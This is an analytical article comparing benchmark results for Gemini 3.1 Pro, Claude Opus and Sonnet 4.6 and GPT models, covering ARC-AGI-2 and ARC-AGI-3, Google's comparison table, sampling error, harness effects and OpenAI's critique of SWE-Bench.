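Anthropic emphasised computer use most. It argued that almost every organisation has old software without an API, which a model can operate if it can click and type as a person does. Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, about the same as Opus 4.6. Claude models had scored in the teens on OSWorld in October 2024, although Anthropic tested its earlier models on the original version. Early testers of Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code preferred it to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5, Anthropic's top model until February, 59% of the time.

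Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on some office tasks. VentureBeat reported that it got 63.3% on a test of financial analysis, against 60.1% for Opus. It also had a higher rating on GDPval-AA, 1633 against 1606, but the two models were effectively tied on that test. With a gap of 27 Elo points, Sonnet would be expected to win only about 54% of comparisons, and Artificial Analysis put its rating within the margin of error of Opus's.

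Elsewhere, Opus 4.6 kept a clear lead over Sonnet 4.6. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Anthropic reported 40.0% for Opus and 33.2% for Sonnet. The company still recommended Opus for restructuring large codebases, coordinating several agents and solving problems where the answer had to be exactly right.

VentureBeat wrote that Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat models that cost five times as much to run. The saving over Opus 4.6 was much smaller, because Sonnet's list prices were three-fifths of Opus's. Sonnet also used more tokens in Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA run, 280 million against 160 million for Opus at equivalent settings. With the same mix of input and output, 280 million Sonnet tokens would cost as much as 168 million Opus tokens, and Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet cost slightly more than Opus to run on this test.

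## The 77.1% score on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark Google named in the text of its Gemini 3.1 Pro announcement. Google reported a "verified score of 77.1%" and called this "more than double the reasoning performance" of Gemini 3 Pro. Latent Space's *Gemini 3.1 Pro 2x 3.0 on ARC* (2026) recorded that Pichai, Hassabis and other senior staff repeated the number on social media the same day. Much of the case that Google had retaken the lead therefore depended on how well the model solved one kind of visual puzzle.

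### How the puzzles work

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of the test in 2019, alongside a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Chollet wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for, so each has its own rule. A puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids. Each grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with cells in up to ten colours. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. This takes no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that small children already have, such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

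In this small invented puzzle, B is a blue cell, R is red, G is grey and a dot is black:

```
Example 1              Example 2              New grid

B . . .     B . . .    R . . .     R . . .    R . . .
. G . .  →  G . . .    G . . .  →  . . . G    . G . G  →  ?
. . G G     G G . .    . G G .     . . G G    G . . .
```

The grey cells slide to the left end of their row if the corner cell is blue and to the right end if it is red. The new grid has a red corner, so the grey cell in the bottom row moves to the far right. The middle row is less certain because its two grey cells have a gap between them, which never happens in the examples. If each cell slides on its own, the gap closes and the row ends in two grey cells. If they move as a block, the row stays as it is because they are already at the edge.

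A test-taker may submit two answers for each new grid, enough to cover both readings here. The ARC Prize Foundation allows the second attempt partly because some of its puzzles are ambiguous. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Models get the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, when the first version was nearly solved. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe four ways its puzzles are harder. Several rules may apply at once, or each step may depend on the result of the one before. The context may change how a rule works, as the corner cell does above. A puzzle may also define its own symbols. For instance, the number of holes in a rectangle may show which colour to give shapes with the same number of holes.

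At first, models could solve almost none of ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues treated anything below 5% as noise. Models could already do well on the older test if they used enough computing power. A preview version of o3 had scored 88% on it in late 2024, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same test for 52 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

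### Hidden puzzles and human testers

ARC-AGI-2 has public puzzles, which anyone may use to train a model, and two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the semi-private set is for testing commercial models. Its puzzles have to pass through the companies' servers, so some could leak. The private set is for an open competition in which entries run offline, so it should be free of leaks.

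The scores in Google's announcement come from the semi-private set. Under its testing policy, the ARC Prize Foundation runs the model itself through the company's API, after the company has agreed not to retain the data. The model cannot search the web or execute code. The foundation runs the test once and calculates the cost from the company's retail prices. It accepts donations from AI companies but says that donors have no influence over testing and no access to the hidden puzzles.

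The leaderboard's 100% score for humans means that each puzzle was solved by some testers. No individual is known to have solved them all. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people from many occupations, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle solved. They kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. Overall, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

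The average human tester probably scored lower on the semi-private set. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that about nine or ten people tried each of those puzzles and an average of about 4.8 solved it, which puts the average tester's score at 53% or less. By that estimate, GPT-5.2 had matched the average tester in December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well above that level.

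The comparison may be a little unfair to the humans. According to the post, they had a fixed 90 minutes and were paid $5 per solution, so they earned most by abandoning hard puzzles quickly. They might have solved more if ARC Prize had given them a set number of puzzles and unlimited time.

### Scores and costs

The table gives the main results up to the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column is the cost per puzzle divided by the share solved.

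| Model | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 69.2% | $3.47 | $5.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February update | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16.10 |

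The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 come from *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Google's comparison table gives Opus 4.6 a slightly lower score, 68.8%. The result for Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize, where Opus 4.5 was listed as the best verified commercial model in early December 2025. Less than three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro doubled that score at under half the cost.

At the high setting, Opus 4.6 cost more than three and a half times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But thezvi reports that Opus could also score in the mid-60s for only modestly more than Gemini's price, so most of the extra money spent at the high setting bought a few extra points.

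The same is true of Deep Think. Its score is equivalent to solving nine more puzzles out of 120 than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an extra cost of about $169 for each additional puzzle solved.

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 19% more per puzzle than Gemini 3 Pro at the same token prices, so it can't have used many more tokens. Until then, the way to get a much better score from Gemini 3 Pro had been to run it in a harness. In late 2025, the company Poetiq built one that had the model check and revise its own solutions, which raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that score without a harness, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

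### "More than double the reasoning performance"

Google's phrase is arithmetically correct, since the score rose by a factor of 2.5, from 31.1% to 77.1%. The share of puzzles that the model failed fell by two-thirds, from 68.9% to 22.9%. By either measure, this is a very large improvement for three months.

"Reasoning performance" is a much broader claim, and a ratio of two scores on one test is poor support for it. The size of the ratio depends on how hard the puzzles are. A model that went from 3% to 9% would triple its score and still fail 91% of the puzzles. No model can double GPT-5.2's score of 52.9%, however well it reasons, because the maximum is 100%. The ratio also varies between tests. On APEX-Agents, which tests agents on professional work, Latent Space reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.5%, an 82% increase over Gemini 3 Pro's 18.4%. Google could fairly have said that its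 model solved two and a half times as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as Gemini 3 Pro.

### A lead of ten puzzles

The set has 120 puzzles, so a score of 77.1% equals 92.5 puzzles. The half puzzle presumably comes from puzzles with two new grids, where the model solved one and missed the other. Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%, or 82.5 puzzles, ten fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A different 120 puzzles of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. If p is the score and n the number of puzzles, the usual estimate of this sampling error is

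standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.771 × 0.229/120) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a very large set of such puzzles could thus plausibly lie anywhere from about 70% to 85%. The error for Opus 4.6 is 4.2 points. For the gap between the two it is √(3.8² + 4.2²), or about 5.7 points, if the errors are independent. The gap of 8.3 points is then only about one and a half standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in seven.

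The errors are probably not independent, because both models attempted the same puzzles and some puzzles are hard for any model. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many puzzles only one of the models solved. If there were 16 of these and Gemini won 13 to 3, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If there were 30 and Gemini won 20 to 10, the figure would be about 10%. So Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably better than Opus 4.6 at these puzzles, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Its 24-point lead over GPT-5.2 is about four standard errors, which is too large to be luck.

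A score from a single run is also somewhat uncertain. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models twice on a stricter test based on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.4 passed 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but passed only 146 in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the five. Of the puzzles it passed at least once, it passed 79% both times.

### Had the models practised?

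A month before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, Chollet and colleagues wrote in their report on the 2025 competition that AI models were now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They meant that a reasoning model that has seen very many puzzles of the same type may do well on hidden puzzles because they are so similar, even if it has never seen any of them. The term usually describes a model that has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones.

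Their evidence came from verifying Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours that 3 and 6 stand for in ARC puzzles. But the prompt had contained only the digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had recognised the format, which strongly suggests that ARC data was well represented in its training.

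The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a company could produce this kind of familiarity on purpose. The company could have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model would have practised on something close to almost any puzzle in the hidden set. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with frontier models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

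Keeping the test puzzles secret does not prevent training on similar ones. ARC Prize also checks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets, but such training would probably raise both scores, so the check could miss it.

ARC Prize said it could not tell whether the training was deliberate or how much it had raised the scores. The public puzzles are meant for training models, so using them breaks no rule. Beger and colleagues note reports that rival models also used ARC material, with o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 both trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Such training is therefore not an obvious explanation for Gemini's lead over Opus.

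In an interview on the day Gemini 3 Pro came out, Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, was puzzled that the model made obvious mistakes on dozens of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025). This is another point in Google's favour, because a model it had drilled on the format would be unlikely to make such mistakes. The argument is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 98% of the ARC-AGI-1 set.

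The colour codes are also poor evidence about the jump from 31.1% to 77.1%. They appeared in the older version of Deep Think, so Google's models had already learned the format when Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. For practice to explain the jump, Google would have had to add much more of it over the following three months. It may have done so, but outsiders don't know what changed, so they can't separate the effect of practice on puzzles from that of better general reasoning.

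Beger and colleagues approached the matter from another side, by asking whether models that produce the right grid have understood the rule. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to do five further things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one

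The three proprietary models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles. Across all five models, only 21% to 58% of puzzles passed all the further tests. On 50 new puzzles the team wrote, the range was 1% to 8%.

Part of this drop is expected, because a model that passed each of five independent tests 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. The team also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to save money. Even so, 8% is very low for puzzles that the team placed between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, and models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly. A correct answer on ARC is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person.

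### From 0.4% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released a very different test, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March 2026, five weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each task is a small game with several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to experiment to work out the controls and rules, and guess what counts as winning. The test has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 private games.

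The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²,

with a cap for players who beat the human figure by a wide margin. If a good human tester needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and a model that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported that not everyone thought this scoring fair, partly because of the squaring.

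ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Here too, the 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Sources differ on which model came first at the launch. eWeek put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. A copy of the leaderboard on Elektrine has GPT-5.4 first with 0.3% and the other two at 0.2%. In the April revision of the foundation's paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.40%.

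It hardly matters which is right. A model would score roughly 0.37% across the 55 games by completing just the first level, a tutorial, in three of them as efficiently as a human. The gap between Opus and Gemini in the revised paper is smaller than the score for one such level. Five weeks after scoring 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed this test almost completely, as did all the other models tested.

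Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Around the start of June, Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead with 1.5%, according to Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by late July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

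Some of the early failure was due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth as many output tokens.

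ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's claim that the harness caused its low scores, a claim OpenAI had an interest in making. With a harness that used OpenAI's memory features, the model scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It keeps the standard harness to test every company's model under the same conditions, and because it thinks a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help.

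Its original reason for avoiding elaborate harnesses was that they can introduce human knowledge of particular games. With one hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, improve a model's memory without giving it any information about the games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro took the test in March under the generic conditions, so part of its failure may also have been due to forgetting. Forgetting can't explain most of its gap with GPT-6 Astra, though, because Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. With the better harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But Astra's standard run cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $18 for each game they finished.

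## Google's comparison table, row by row

In its announcement, Google called Gemini 3.1 Pro "a step forward in core reasoning" and compared it only with its own Gemini 3 Pro. On its product page, Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 "raises the bar across a wide range of benchmarks" but did not name any model it had passed. DeepLearning.AI went further with the headline *Gemini Takes the Lead*, largely because the model had come first in an outside firm's overall ranking. Machine Herald (2026) reported that the model topped 12 of 18 benchmarks.

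Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has a table comparing it with its predecessor and four rival models from OpenAI and Anthropic. thezvi credited Google for including tests that Opus 4.6 won and for quickly adding Sonnet 4.6, which was two days old.

### Ten leads, three ties and six losses

Google's table has 20 rows of results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score in 19 of them. The version below compares each of those scores with the best score from any other model in the row, which is sometimes Gemini 3 Pro.

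| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best other score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 77.1% | 68.8% (Opus 4.6) | +8.3 |
| MCP Atlas | Multi-step work with software tools | 69.2% | 61.3% (Sonnet 4.6) | +7.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Hard academic questions | 44.4% | 40.0% (Opus 4.6) | +4.4 |
| APEX-Agents | Long professional tasks | 33.5% | 29.8% (Opus 4.6) | +3.7 |
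| Terminal-Bench 2.0, common harness | Command-line tasks | 68.5% | 65.4% (Opus 4.6) | +3.1 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 59% | 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) | +3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 94.3% | 92.4% (GPT-5.2) | +1.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 85.9% | 84.0% (Opus 4.6) | +1.9 |
| MMMLU | Questions in many languages | 92.6% | 91.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) | +0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Competitive programming | 2887 Elo | 2439 (Gemini 3 Pro) | +448 |
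| τ2-bench, Telecom | Customer service | 99.3% | 99.3% (Opus 4.6) | 0 |
| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | Retrieval from long texts | 84.9% | 84.9% (Sonnet 4.6) | 0 |
| MRCR v2, a million tokens | Retrieval from very long texts | 26.3% | 26.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 80.6% | 80.8% (Opus 4.6) | −0.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 80.5% | 81.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) | −0.5 |
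| τ2-bench, Retail | Customer service | 90.8% | 91.9% (Opus 4.6) | −1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, search and code | Hard academic questions | 51.4% | 53.1% (Opus 4.6) | −1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software engineering | 54.2% | 56.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | −2.6 |
| GDPval-AA | Office tasks | 1317 Elo | 1633 (Sonnet 4.6) | −316 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads alone on ten rows, ties on three and trails on six. On MMMU-Pro it trails only its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 3 Pro is left out, 18 rows still have a rival's score, and 3.1 Pro leads on 11 of them, ties on two and trails on five.

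Machine Herald's "12 of 18" probably comes from dropping the million-token row, where no rival has a score, and counting the other two ties as wins. Other reports said 13 of 16. The table covers 16 named benchmarks, three of which have two rows with Gemini scores. Rivals are clearly ahead on three benchmarks, the two SWE-Bench tests and GDPval-AA. That leaves 13 for Gemini only if Humanity's Last Exam is judged by the version without tools and τ2-bench by its telecom half, so 13 of 16 is the more generous count.

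The result also depends on the opponent. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.2 on 16 of the 18 rows they share. It won 11 of the 16 rows it shares with Opus 4.6, tied one and lost four. It shares only two rows with GPT-5.3-Codex, and each model won one.

### Leads of a few questions

Many of these gaps are too small to show which model is better. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks, so Gemini's 80.6% is 403 tasks and Opus 4.6's 80.8% is 404. By the formula used above for ARC-AGI-2, the sampling error on Gemini's score is

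√(0.806 × 0.194/500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points, nine times the gap between the two models. Anthropic found that a changed prompt, which told Opus to use its tools more than 100 times and write its own tests first, raised the score to 81.4%. That is worth about three tasks.

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Gemini's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-5.2 is about four questions. The sampling error is 1.6 points for Gemini, 1.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.5 for the gap, so two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than 40% of the time. Anthropic's table lists GPT-5.2 at 93.2%, which is probably the score of the more expensive Pro version. Against that score, Gemini's lead would be two questions. Gemini missed about 11 questions, so no later model can beat it by more than 5.7 points.

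The same calculation works for other rows where the number of tasks is known. Each gap is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best rival.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap in points | Gap in tasks | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | +3.1 | 3 | 7.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | +1.9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 500 | −0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | −2.6 | 19 | 2.6 |
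| BrowseComp | 1,266 | +1.9 | 24 | 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | +4.4 | 110 | 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, search and code | 2,500 | −1.7 | 43 | 1.4 |

These error estimates are somewhat too large, because the models attempted the same tasks and companies often average many runs. Anthropic, for example, ran SWE-Bench Verified 25 times and every Terminal-Bench task 15 times. Averaging reduces the random variation in a model's results on each task, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. Even with smaller errors, only the lead on Humanity's Last Exam without tools is large enough to rule out chance with any confidence.

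Opus 4.6 moves ahead on the same exam when the models can use search and code. Anthropic let it use up to three million tokens per question, summarizing its work along the way, and had another Claude model grade the answers. Google may have tested its own model quite differently. It took most rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports for the Deep Think update a week earlier, according to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026). Nearly all the Opus figures here match Anthropic's, so Google seems to have done the same again, which would mean that each company chose the settings for its own model's scores.

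First place on BrowseComp depends on how Opus 4.6 is run. Google's table lists its score working alone, 84.0%, which is below Gemini's 85.9%. When Anthropic had one copy of Opus assign research to other copies, the score was 86.8%, above Gemini's.

Gemini's lead on MCP Atlas is more secure. Even the 62.7% that Opus scored at high effort was 6.5 points behind.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the choice of harness

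Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well a model works at a command line. One task, quoted by the benchmarking firm Vals AI, is to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes and at least 62% accurate on unseen reviews.

The harness gives the model the task, then runs the commands it writes and returns the output until the model stops or time runs out. It also controls how much of a long output the model sees and what happens when a command fails. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and harness because the harness can affect them so much. Some harnesses also lock or change the model's reasoning effort in ways an outside tester can't correct.

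Google gave results in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any company's models, and added a separate row for the best score a company had reported in another harness:

| Model | Terminus-2 | OpenAI's Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.2% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scores 3.8 points below Gemini when run in Terminus-2 and 8.8 points above it when run in Codex. OpenAI's engineers optimized the Codex harness for this model, which probably explains part of the 12.6-point difference. That gap is larger than the seven points Anthropic measured for GPT-5.2-Codex. In Terminus-2, GPT-5.3-Codex no longer leads Opus 4.6.

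There is some doubt about the 64.7%. The model's API was still closed to outsiders, so the number may come from a tester with early access. It also exactly matches the score Anthropic measured for the older GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's tool, though this may be a coincidence.

The Terminus-2 column is the better guide for a developer who wants to build a model into their own software. For someone who pays for Codex, 77.3% is closer to what they are buying, because Codex includes the harness. But comparing OpenAI's model in its best harness with Gemini in a generic one is unfair, because Gemini also improves with a better harness. By late April 2026, Gemini had reached 74.8% in one, according to Codesota's *Terminus-KIRA / Gemini 3.1 Pro*, and 80.2% in another, according to Codesota's *TongAgents / Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The higher score is almost 12 points above Gemini's Terminus-2 score, about the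 same gain that GPT-5.3-Codex got from Codex.

Scores also depend on the computers used for the test. A task that compiles a large program or trains a model can run out of memory or time even if the tested model's plan was sound. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* found a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources, about twice Gemini's lead over Opus. Scores also vary between testers, even for the same model in the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2% in Google's *Start building with Gemini 3*, 56.2% when Anthropic tested it and 56.9% in Google's February table.

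Terminal-Bench's developers have since repaired some of its tasks. With version 2.1, the score of Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code rose by 12.1 points, according to the data company Snorkel AI. Snorkel's table for that version also has Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus-2, by 73.9% to 65.6%. This reverses Google's result and is odd enough that the two runs may have differed in some other way. In version 4.0, the developers adjusted the time, processors and memory for the tasks, using the method from Anthropic's experiments, and removed tasks that had become too easy.

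### OpenAI gives up on SWE-Bench Verified

Four days after Google's release, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Each task in the benchmark comes from a real problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check that the model's fix solves the problem and doesn't break anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

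OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required details the task description didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

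A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 all scored between 79.6% and 80.8%, a range of six tasks. The benchmark therefore had few fair tasks left that could separate them.

A model can still pass a faulty task if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the report didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1.

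OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task from little more than its identification number. OpenAI did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google trained it on public web documents, which probably included some of the tasks too.

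OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its own GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score on that benchmark in Google's table, so the recommendation suited OpenAI. But the evidence against the old benchmark, which included the behaviour of OpenAI's own model, doesn't depend on the company's motives.

OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The problems included overly strict tests, tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and instructions that pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

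GPT-5.3-Codex leads Gemini by 19 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, but more than 200 tasks in that set are broken. The two SWE-Bench rows, where Gemini trails, are therefore poor evidence that it was worse at software engineering.

### Blank cells and a million tokens

GPT-5.3-Codex has figures in only three of the 20 rows. OpenAI had published few results for it, and without API access Google would have been unable to run most of the other tests. The model specialized in programming, so it might not have led many of the academic rows, but its absence from them makes Gemini's count less impressive than it looks.

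Other missing scores mean that some leads are over fewer models. Neither Claude model has a score on LiveCodeBench Pro, so Gemini's large lead there is only over GPT-5.2 and Google's own older model. Neither has a score on SWE-Bench Pro either, and Sonnet 4.6 has none on APEX-Agents.

The million-token row of MRCR v2 is more misleading. Google entered "Not supported" for GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That was true of GPT-5.2, but both Claude models accepted a million tokens in beta, and Opus 4.6 had scored 76% at that length in Anthropic's own test.

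Google's technical defence, given in Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for the later Gemini 3.5 Flash, is that the test doesn't fit into other companies' context windows. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so a document that is just under a million tokens for Gemini can be longer for Claude. Anthropic had found that some of the problems exceeded the limit of its public API, so it ran them with an internal setting. On the problems that did fit, Opus scored within a point of its full result.

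The two companies' scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic used a version of the test published by OpenAI, while Google used its own dataset. Still, outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% on the OpenAI version at this length, close to the 26.3% Google reported on its own. Opus's lead of about 50 points is far too large to come from such differences. If the table had included Opus's score, Gemini would have gone from a tie for first place to its largest percentage-point loss in the table, and Gemini's totals would have been ten leads, two ties and seven losses.

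Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same as Gemini 3 Pro on this test. The ability to accept a million tokens had been one of the Gemini line's selling points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro usually failed to find the right passage in an input that long.

Google left some benchmarks out of the table entirely. The table has no row for the computer-use test OSWorld, on which both Claude models had scored over 72%. It also omits Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Gemini 3 Pro had held the record with a final balance of $5,478 until Opus 4.6 reached $8,018.

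### Office work

Gemini's clearest defeat among the scores Google did print is on GDPval-AA, the office-work test with an AI judge. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is 1633 − 1317 = 316 points, which the Elo formula turns into an expected win rate for Sonnet of

1 / (1 + 10^(−316/400)) ≈ 0.86.

Sonnet should therefore produce a better document, spreadsheet or presentation than Gemini 3.1 Pro about six times out of seven. Opus 4.6 should beat Gemini about 84% of the time. GPT-5.2 should beat it about 70% of the time, although Gemini had beaten GPT-5.2 on nearly every other row. Gemini 3.1 Pro did improve on Gemini 3 Pro and should win two out of three comparisons with it.

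*Gemini Takes the Lead* gives the same results as 40% for Gemini and 57% for Sonnet. It also lists GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ahead of Gemini at 45%. These percentages are probably rescaled Elo ratings rather than shares of tasks completed, since subtracting 500 from each rating and dividing by 2,000 gives 41% for Gemini and 57% for Sonnet.

The choice of judge doesn't easily explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's defeat. The judge was Gemini 3 Pro, and if an AI judge favors work that resembles its own, this should have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro.

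APEX-Agents also tests professional work, and here Gemini came first, with 33.5%. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers created its tasks, which require a model to work across several applications (TechInformed, 2026). When the benchmark appeared in January, the best score was 24.0%, set by Gemini 3 Flash, Google's smaller and cheaper model. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore improved on Google's previous best by 40%, about half its 82% gain over Gemini 3 Pro.

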